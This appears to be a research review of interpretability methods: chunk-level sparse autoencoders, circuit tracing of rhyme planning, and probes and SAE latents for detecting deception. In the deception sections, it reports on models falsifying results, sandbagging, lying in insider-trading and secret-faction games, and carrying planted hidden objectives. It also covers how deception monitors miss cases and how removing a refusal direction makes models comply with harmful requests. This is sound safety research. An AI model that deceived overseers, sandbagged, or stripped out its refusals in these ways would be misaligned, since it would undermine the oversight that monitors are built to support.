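An ordinary SAE produces a new list of features for every token, but an argument or a change of plan can span several sentences. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which expresses backtracking without any single word that signals it. "Please wait by the entrance" contains "wait", a typical signal word, but expresses no backtracking.

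They trained SAEs on average activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, using layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. One design, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the chunk's own average. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. The model processes the two chunks separately. A shared topic helps with that prediction, but exact wording seldom does. A third design combines the two tasks.

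To compare the dictionaries, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 random latents from each and looked at ten passages that strongly activated each latent. They counted a latent as high-level if at least six of the passages shared a concept that no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain. By this measure, 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk latents were high-level, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE. After the researchers removed the words that usually signal backtracking, Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the backtracking, while two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

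Some of this advantage follows from averaging. Suppose each activation is the sum of a context part, which stays the same throughout a chunk and has a variance of 1, and a token part, which changes independently from token to token and has a variance of 4. Context makes up 20% of the variance at a single token. In an average over 64 tokens, the token part's variance falls to 4/64, so context makes up 94%. Latents that represent tokens therefore do much less to reduce the reconstruction error of an SAE trained on averages.

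The result is still informative, because the contextual information had to be in the activations already, and the token-level SAEs failed to use it. It also agrees with Dooms and Wilhelm's finding that latents became more complex once a lookup table accounted for the tokens. But averaging discards token order and the position of each piece of information, so chunk-level latents are better suited to identifying what a passage is about than to tracing how the model computes its next word. The study reports results from only one layer, so it can't show whether token-level SAEs miss more in deeper layers.

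### Single directions that work in the middle layers

The strongest evidence against a general failure in the middle layers is that researchers have found simple directions there for behaviour they care about. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) tested 13 open chat models. The researchers computed the average activation on harmful requests, subtracted the average on harmless ones, and chose the layer and token position where the resulting direction worked best. The chosen layer was often in the middle of the model. If $\hat{r}$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, they could remove it from an activation $x$ by computing

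$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Removing it at every layer made the models comply with most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

*Persona Vectors* (2025), from Anthropic and collaborators, used a similar subtraction for character traits, including malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. The researchers prompted a model to show a trait or to avoid it, and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. They could strengthen or weaken the trait by adding or subtracting this vector, and use it to detect changes in the model's character during training.

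Neither method requires a complete dictionary of features or a layer that resembles a lookup table. A single direction may be enough to monitor or change one known behaviour, even if the rest of the layer is hard to untangle.

A direction that predicts or controls a behaviour can still simplify how the model represents it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe predicts the character count after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the model represents the count on a curve in six dimensions. A probe that outputs one number would not have revealed the curve or the heads that rotate it. Refusal may be similar, since *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found several independent directions that control it, and regions spanned by more than one direction. These methods also start with examples of the behaviour, so they can't find features that nobody has thought to look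 for. Finding those features is the main reason for training an SAE.

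## Where does planning appear in the layers, and how much of it has been decomposed?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the last word of a rhyming couplet and found latents for candidate rhymes already active before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to write that line one word at a time and choose a rhyme only at the end. This finding is the clearest case of researchers decomposing a plan, and evidence that their methods can reach beyond the near-lookup work of early layers. But the plan was for a single word, the paper's account of it gives no layer numbers, and most of the open models that others have tested don't seem to plan rhymes in the same way.

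### Planning and predictability

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model plans internally. The first, forward planning, is that the model has a representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to produce a context that suits the word. A poet who decides to end a line on "rabbit" and then writes "like a starving" to lead up to it meets both conditions.

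Being able to predict a later word from a model's activations doesn't show that the model planned it. If a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers, but the model needs no plan to produce them. Hanna and Ameisen's other example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin doesn't affect the word in between.

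Much of the earlier evidence concerned whether a model's later output could be predicted from its activations. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), probes predicted properties of a model's coming response, such as its structure and content, and did better on larger models within the same family. This shows that the activations contain information about the response, but not that the model uses it to choose its next words.

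### How circuit tracing works

The rhyme result came from circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Circuit Tracing*. An SAE shows what a layer represents, while circuit tracing is meant to show how latents produce other latents and finally the output.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all of a model's MLPs together. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can help reconstruct the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latents that read there have activations

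$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

and the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training works much as it does for an SAE, but with the squared error summed over all layers.

The cross-layer transcoder helps with cross-layer superposition and also makes explanations shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents at layer 1.

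Next, the researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder and leave the attention sublayers in place to form the replacement model. This model makes mistakes, so they build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values in the original model, and add a vector at each layer and token to make up for whatever the transcoder missed. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The added vectors, called error nodes, influence later latents, but the explanation does not account for them.

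With attention and normalization frozen, one latent's effect on another is a simple product. If latent $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the weight from $s$ to $t$ is $w_{s \to t}$, the effect is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

and the effects on $t$ add up to its total input before the threshold. An attribution graph is a map of these effects, with the prompt's tokens at one end and the possible next tokens at the other. Suppose a "rabbit" latent receives 5 from latents for an "-it" rhyme, 3 from latents for "carrot" and 2 from error nodes. Its total input is 10, and the graph leaves a fifth of it unexplained.

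A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it to the most influential parts. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior explained. They then group similar latents by hand. Finally, they change some of the latents in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They need this check because the graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer as the original in a different way.

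### How much of the model the graphs capture

Ameisen and colleagues tested the uncorrected replacement model of an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million latents. It picked the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

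The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 active latents per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 21.7%, even with 30 million latents, 235 of them active. Both errors are averages over layers, so we can't tell from them whether the transcoder does worse in the layers where a model plans.

Errors also build up along a chain of latents. If every latent gets a fifth of its input from error nodes, a researcher can trace only $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of the final effect back to the prompt through three steps. Something similar happens in a real graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". When Ameisen and colleagues weighted the nodes by importance, 80% of their input came from sources other than error nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back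 to the prompt's tokens. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the traceable share was 37%.

In some prompts, the error nodes hide nearly everything. One prompt used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal.

The method also leaves attention unexplained. It freezes attention patterns, so a graph can show what information moved between two tokens but not why the model attended from one to the other. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended there because the word before it was "Aunt". A rhyme also depends on attending to an earlier word, so this gap matters for couplets.

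The interventions give the graphs moderate support. On 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent. In another test, researchers made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement. The two models' responses pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but became less similar over the following layers.

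Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases, which include the rhyming couplet, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Rabbit or habit

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines, where latents for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit". These latents then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

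That is forward planning, and the researchers tested for backward planning by making a graph for "like", a word in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" latents appeared in it and promoted latents for comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison and leads up to the other candidate, "habit".

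The researchers also tried replacing the plan. They suppressed both candidate words and activated a latent for "green", repeating the experiment at each token. The intervention changed the last word only when they applied it at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

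These experiments meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, and I know of no stronger causal evidence for a plan inside a language model.

To change an output, however, the team often had to push latents to negative multiples of their normal activation or inject them at well above their usual level. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the latents capture only part of the real mechanism.

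Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan or the transcoder has no latent for some of the words it plans. The graphs can't show which, because a plan hidden in the error nodes looks the same as no plan.

### Do open models plan their rhymes?

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Haiku because its weights are private. But Anthropic has released a library for circuit tracing on open models, and Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations. The results for rhyme planning in open models are mostly negative.

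Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted an SAE latent as part of a plan if it promoted a later word and suppressing it early changed the next token and the words in between and removed the later word. No latents met these criteria, and those that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised.

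Hanna and Ameisen reached a similar conclusion about Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each layer. Latents that detect the approaching end of the second line make the model attend to the end of the first. The model then copies latents for the rhyming sound forward and produces a word that fits. When the researchers replaced the sound latents at the end of the first line with those of another rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. This test could miss weak backward planning because the researchers were still steering the model towards the new rhyme when they compared the two sets of words, and strong steering might hide a small difference.

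A negative result from an SAE or transcoder may only mean that the dictionary missed the plan. Ma and Rui (2026) avoided this problem in *Where's the Plan?* by patching whole activations. They took pairs of first lines that differ in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at one token from one line's run into the other's. They then counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the last word of the line the activations came from. The table shows the results of patching every layer at once.

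| Model | Patching the last word of line one | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma 3 27B used information stored at the line break. But probes could decode the coming rhyme there in the largest model of each family, and in every size of Gemma 3. A researcher using only probes would have concluded that several of these models plan at the line break. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B.

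Ma and Rui used only five pairs of lines. They checked the final rhyme but not the words before it, so their result for Gemma 3 27B is evidence of forward planning only. The model may have stored the sound it needed to match without choosing a word.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) conclude the opposite, that implicit planning is universal and begins at about one billion parameters. They tested 23 open models by adding a steering vector at either the last word of the first line or the line break. The vector was the difference between the average activations for two rhyme sounds. Steering Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

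Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Steering the last word of the first line is a little like editing the prompt. In the Gemma 2 9B example, the first line ended in "wing". Replacing that word with "night" would change the rhyme even in a model with no lookahead.

Maar and colleagues provide better evidence by testing the words that come before the rhyme. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to fill in the ending. All the models produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the remaining words did make that sound more likely. Shared subject matter could explain some of this, since a line about darkness makes "night" or "light" a likely ending even if the model wasn't planning a rhyme. Most plausibly, many models steer slightly towards a rhyme in advance, but few store a plan at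 the line break as Haiku does.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported a replication of the Haiku result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but a July 2026 correction reported that the line break has no causal effect in either model. Jacopin had injected rhyme latents at each token and found a sharp effect at a single position. In one Gemma example, the probability of "around" rose from less than one in ten million to 0.48. That position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme, where a latent that promotes "around" can directly make the model output it.

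### Shorter plans

Models that don't plan a whole line may still plan a word or two ahead. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". All the models did well when the right article was "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model also got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the two smallest always chose "a".

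The researchers found latents for the planned word already active at "is". Setting them to zero made the models worse at choosing "an" but hardly affected "a", which makes sense if "a" is the default and the models need the planned word only to choose "an". Multiplying them by five helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models with cases they had got wrong. To test whether a latent such as "accountant" promotes "an" directly, the researchers froze all the other latents and repeated the experiment. The effect was much weaker, so the planned-word latents act partly through other latents, such as those for saying "a" or "an".

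Nainani and colleagues found some short-range planning when a model writes code. On 60 programming problems that Gemma 2 2B could solve, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. In one problem, it had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Just before it wrote "digits", a latent was already promoting "sort", which came almost immediately afterwards. When the researchers suppressed that latent, the model began a different program, which failed the tests.

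### Which layers hold the plan?

The best evidence on depth comes from Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. In the early layers, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, while patching the line break had no effect. This reversed around layer 30, near the middle of the model. The effect at the line break peaked at layer 33, where patching that layer alone changed the rhyme 63% of the time.

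Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of these heads give at least 95% of their attention to the last word of the first line. When Ma and Rui patched only the information that passed from that word through the five heads, the rhyme changed 57% of the time, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector at the best layer. Patching MLP outputs at the line break had no effect, so a method that decomposes only MLPs can miss an important part of a plan. This analysis describes precisely how a middle-layer computation moves information, and it did not need a dictionary of latents.

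In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the "sort" latent was also in the middle, at layer 17. Nainani and colleagues traced two other coding plans back to layer 0, but these are less convincing. One was supposedly a plan to write the "2" in a formula for tetrahedral numbers, and it began at the word "find" in the instructions. If the instructions used the benchmark's normal wording, "to find the nth tetrahedral number", then "tetrahedral" came after "find". A vector can't depend on later tokens, so in that case the latent at "find" could not have been a plan for that formula. Suppressing it may have changed the program just by distorting the instruction.

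We know that Haiku's plan appears at the line break, but not in which layers. A layer number would also be hard to interpret. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and may write to all the later ones, and the transcoder tends to merge repeated steps into the earliest latent, as it did with Copenhagen. A "rabbit" latent assigned to an early layer could therefore have most of its effect in the middle layers.

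### Goals that no single word can name

In all of these experiments, the goal was a word, a number or a sound. In Ma and Rui's couplets, it came about eight tokens after the line break on average. None of the studies looked for a goal that guides a model through a long conversation or project, so they provide no evidence about whether current methods could decompose one.

These plans are also easier to find because the goal is a word. The "green" latent that Lindsey and colleagues injected fires on the word "green" in many contexts, and Hanna and Ameisen's planning latents likewise seem to represent the planned word in general, not only when the model is planning it. A researcher can recognize such a plan because its main part is a latent for a familiar word. This would be harder for a goal such as keeping a user from noticing a mistake, which has no single word to look for. The rhyme result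 shows that decomposition can work on planning, but researchers could still use words as ready-made names for latents, as they can in early layers.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from a direction that stands for a whole action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and tracing its causes. This is technically possible, but they note that few researchers have tried it. Someone would first have to find the right direction, and the error nodes and frozen attention patterns would still leave gaps in the trace.

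Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about using their method to check whether a model is safe. They think it might catch some hidden reasoning by luck, but see a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that matters. They would treat a search that found nothing as only modest evidence that a model isn't dangerous.

The negative results from open models may not last, either. Hanna and Ameisen point out that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning, because the training text always supplies the correct next word, even after the model has predicted the wrong one. When a model learns by reinforcement from its own outputs, a bad choice of "a" or "an" limits what it can write next, so it might learn to plan further ahead.

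## Where does deception appear in the layers, and do learned features catch it?

Simple probes on a language model's middle layers can often distinguish false or dishonest answers from honest ones. SAE latents have usually done no better, and sometimes clearly worse. But in almost all of these experiments, researchers instructed or heavily prompted the model to lie, so the results are weak evidence about whether either method would catch a model that deceived people without being asked to.

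### What a detector could be reading

Suppose a model writes "all the tests passed" after seeing one fail. Its activations may represent that the statement is false. They may also represent the concept of deception, as they would if the model were summarizing a fraud trial. And the model may be deceiving the reader, meaning that it writes the sentence to make the reader believe the tests passed. A model grading a geography quiz represents wrong answers as false without deceiving anyone, so a detector that responds only to falsehood will flag honest work.

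Most probe studies measure falsehood. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of true and false statements, including facts about the world, logical inferences and facts about fictional characters. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others but was barely better than guessing on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In these lies, the model had answered a science question one way and then switched to the answer preferred by a user who claimed to be an expert.

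The probes did equally badly on a test that separates falsehood from dishonesty. The user asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the request and counted as the lie. Because this reverses the labels, a probe that tracked only literal falsehood should score close to 0, while one that tracked dishonesty towards the user should score close to 1. The probes scored near 0.55, which suggests that they tracked neither well.

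*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, comes closer to measuring the concept of deception. Its probes used activations from layer 27 of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of another model, Gemini, performing tasks. A probe for falsified results reached an AUROC of 0.979. Because the transcripts were Gemini's, the probe detected GLM's recognition of falsification rather than an intention to falsify results.

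In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained probes to tell the two apart. Writing these arguments is closer to debating than to lying, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not capture true deception.

### Which layers work best

Much of this work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on scenarios that give a model a reason to lie. In one, a model playing a stock trader can act on an inside tip and then has to explain the trade to its boss. Another involves sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

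In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) reused these scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B, reading layer 15 of 32. A probe trained only on role-played deception had an AUROC of 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading scenario and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the test scenarios scored between 0.87 and 0.95. So the layer contained the information needed to detect deception in every case, but the direction learned from role-play often didn't transfer to the test scenarios.

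Several studies have compared layers. One, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), told models to answer factual questions truthfully or deceptively and predicted their answers from their activations.

| Study | Model | What the probe tells apart | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxo and colleagues | Six Qwen 2.5 models, 1.5–14 billion parameters | Arguments for right and wrong answers | About two-thirds of the way |
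| *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* | Llama 3.1 8B | Coming answers of "True" and "False" | Around layer 14 of 32 |
| *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* | Gemma 2 9B | Coming answers of "True" and "False" | Around layer 21 of 42 |
| Ying and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | True and false statements | Layer 33 of 80 |

All of these are middle layers. In the early layers, Boxo and colleagues found accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. That makes sense, because whether an argument supports a wrong answer depends on the question and the whole passage, and can't be looked up from individual tokens or short phrases. Accuracy also depended on model size. Probes on the 1.5-billion-parameter models were close to chance even at their best, while those on the larger models reached 70–80%, and over 90% on a model distilled for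 reasoning.

Depth seems to matter much less past the middle of a model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared truth probes in nine models at the halfway point, the three-quarter point and the last layer. Only one of twelve comparisons with the last layer showed a clear difference, with the halfway probe scoring 0.024 higher in AUROC.

The type of lie can affect how well a probe detects deception more than the layer does. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) probed Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, at 20% and 66% of its depth. They tested the probes on four kinds of lie that weren't in the training data. The table gives the AUROC of their simplest probe.

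| What counts as a lie | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Making a false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question about a dangerous subject | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the early layer separates lies from honest answers better when the subject is dangerous, perhaps because deeper layers lose surface cues that the probes rely on. The third row doesn't really support this. The deeper layer's AUROC of 0.31 becomes 0.69 if every verdict is reversed, so it separated the answers slightly better than the early layer, but in the wrong direction. The fourth row is more extreme, and reversing the verdicts would give about 0.86 at either depth. But nobody would know to reverse them without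 labelled examples of that kind of lie.

They also trained a probe on half of each test and scored it on the other half, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the answer had been deceptive. Its scores ranged from 0.75 to 1.00 at the early depth and from 0.82 to 1.00 at the later one. Most of the poor scores in the table therefore seem to come from what the probe behind them learned, not from a lack of information at that depth.

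A detector with a very high AUROC can still be of limited use, because a monitor run on millions of conversations must raise few false alarms. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 56.8% of deceptive transcripts when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%, and an agent would still set off about one false alarm per 100 neutral turns on average.

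### Reading a lie and causing it

The layer where a probe works best need not be the layer where the model settles on a lie. Later layers can copy or strengthen a signal that an earlier layer wrote, which makes it easier to read. Suppose layer 10 shifts the activations for lies by one standard deviation along some direction, and by layer 20 other layers have increased the shift to three. If the activations follow a bell curve with the same spread in both cases, a probe along that direction has an AUROC of

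$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the shift in standard deviations and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. That comes to 0.76 at layer 10 and 0.98 at layer 20. A researcher who looked only at the probe scores would pick layer 20, even though layer 10 had made the difference.

A probe can also detect a lie after the fact. Yoo and Skapars average activations over the whole response, as Ying and colleagues do when they test their probes. By the later tokens, the false claim is already in the text, and the probe may only be detecting that the model represents the claim as false. Such a probe can still be useful for monitoring, but it doesn't locate the computation that produced the lie.

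Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, checked whether a truth probe reads the same latents that the model uses. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively and studied layer 20 of 42, next to the best layer for probing. If $w$ is the probe's direction, $h$ the activation, $f_i$ the activity of SAE latent $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder column, the probe's score is roughly

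$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i)$$

One ranking of the latents used the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how strongly the probe would respond to each one. Another used how much a small change in each latent would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

Removing 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the difference was smaller. Removing the shared latents then flipped 12% of the answers and removing the probe-only ones flipped 8.5%, so the probe-only latents had some effect on the model too.

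Part of the mismatch comes from ignoring how active each latent is. A latent with $w \cdot d_i = 5$ and an activity of 0.01 adds only 0.05 to the probe's score, while one with $w \cdot d_i = 0.5$ and an activity of 4 adds 2. When Tiwari and colleagues accounted for activity, the 16 latents they selected flipped 17.6% of the answers.

None of this made the model more honest. Removing the shared latents changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, regardless of the correct answer. Ying and colleagues also found that a direction that can be used to read truth from the model may not help control it. Steering along a truth direction specific to one kind of statement made the model more confident in correct answers, but steering along the direction that worked for every kind made it slightly worse. Single directions in the middle layers can still work for control,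 since those for refusal and character traits have been easier to use.

### Latents named after deception

Unlike a probe, an SAE might catch deception without labelled examples of lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which a model secretly leads one of two factions. Other players ask which side it is on, and it can win by lying. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

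They then looked at latents in Gemma Scope SAEs with automatically generated labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most did not activate during the lies. Of the latents they highlight, only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

Researchers turned more than 100 latents related to deception, secrecy and identity up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying. Suppressing a latent for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas, so the controls worked for an ordinary topic. The public SAE for this model from Goodfire, the company whose tools the researchers used, reads layer 50 of 80, which is a middle layer by the 30–75% convention.

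The inactive latents are less surprising given how they were labeled. An automated label describes the text that activates a latent, so "deception and betrayal" probably came from passages about people doing those things. A model that writes "I am a Liberal" is lying in the game, but its words aren't about deception, so a latent for the concept could work perfectly and still not activate. Templeton and colleagues gave a similar warning about the deception latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionary might even contain a latent that activates when the model lies but has a label that doesn't mention lying.

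The steering result has exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once sometimes stopped the lie but badly damaged the model's writing. Turning up a latent for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty admissions. The experiments used few trials and tested lies that the prompt strongly encouraged by telling the model to play "ruthlessly to win".

DeLeeuw and colleagues report better results from unlabelled latents in an insider-trading test with 149 prompts. When they plotted the latents' activity in two dimensions, responses that made the illegal trade formed separate clusters from refusals. But they classified responses by whether the model traded, not by whether it lied about the trade. The latents that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". Latents that only detect text about placing trades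 could produce the same clusters.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* also reports latents that separate the truthful and deceptive conditions. One at layer 16 fired almost only when the model was told to be truthful, and one at layer 32 fired almost only when it was told to deceive. The researchers had picked the two latents at each layer that differed most between conditions, so some separation was guaranteed. The two sets of prompts also contained different instructions, so a latent that only detected the instruction would show the same pattern.

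### Dictionaries against plain probes

The most careful comparison of the two methods is about harmful requests, not deception. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained detectors at layer 20 of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B to recognize users with harmful intent. They then tested the detectors on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

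On the new data, a plain probe scored an AUROC of 0.999, and a detector built from about 20 latents did noticeably worse, although it fit the training data well. No single latent could fit even the training data well. The researchers had expected detectors built from a few latents to do better on the new data, because a plain probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, whereas a few well-chosen latents should capture only the concepts that matter.

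The SAE's reconstruction lost some of the relevant information. A plain probe trained on the reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the real activations when the test data resembled the training data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap between the latents and the plain probe, which suggests that the SAE's original training text was part of the problem.

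The latents did help find a flaw in the data. One of the best latents at picking out harmless requests was responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this flaw before the comparison, which probably helped the plain probe as well. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws too, and that adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary ones gave no consistent improvement.

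Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which plain probes detected deception itself better than SAE probes did. After these and other disappointing results, Smith and Rajamanoharan's team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Discussing the post, Sam Marks objected that the test is weak evidence of how well SAEs decompose a model. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalize better, because a classifier built from a few concepts may have no advantage over one that can use everything. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap implied the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

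Marks is also the first author of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the best-known result in favor of SAEs in this area. Researchers planted a hidden objective in a model, and SAEs helped teams that didn't know the objective find it. This is closer to the intended use of SAEs, since the teams had no labelled examples to train a probe on. However, Marks later pointed out that semantic search, which finds text by meaning, was a good baseline for the same task. The teams could have learned much of what they needed from the training data without looking inside the model. Finding a planted objective is also a different task from detecting a lie as the model produces it.

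### Why good test cases are scarce

To know whether any detector works on real deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough such examples.

One obstacle is that a misleading response can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without thinking about what they believe, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To check this, researchers have to change what the target knows and see whether the model's behavior changes, but few tests do this.

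Role-play makes the labels uncertain too. In one test prompt, a secret service agent has to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was false, but it included stage directions, as fiction might. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini often guessed AI safety researchers. If the model treats the exchange as a story, it may have no deceptive intent for a detector to find.

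A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers think this happened when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. The first row of the Mistral table depends on lies of roughly this kind.

The labels for dangerous subjects have a similar weakness. In an earlier version of that test, Gemma 3 27B followed the instruction to answer with a single letter, gave a wrong answer, and then said it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to mislead someone would be unlikely to say so. The creators have since revised the test, but the example shows that a wrong answer can be a compromise between refusing and following the required format.

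A model's written reasoning can sometimes settle whether it is being deceptive, because the reasoning may include an explicit intention to deceive. But if researchers rely on it for all their labels, they will mark deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write out that intention. They could end up with a detector that works only when the model has written out its plan.

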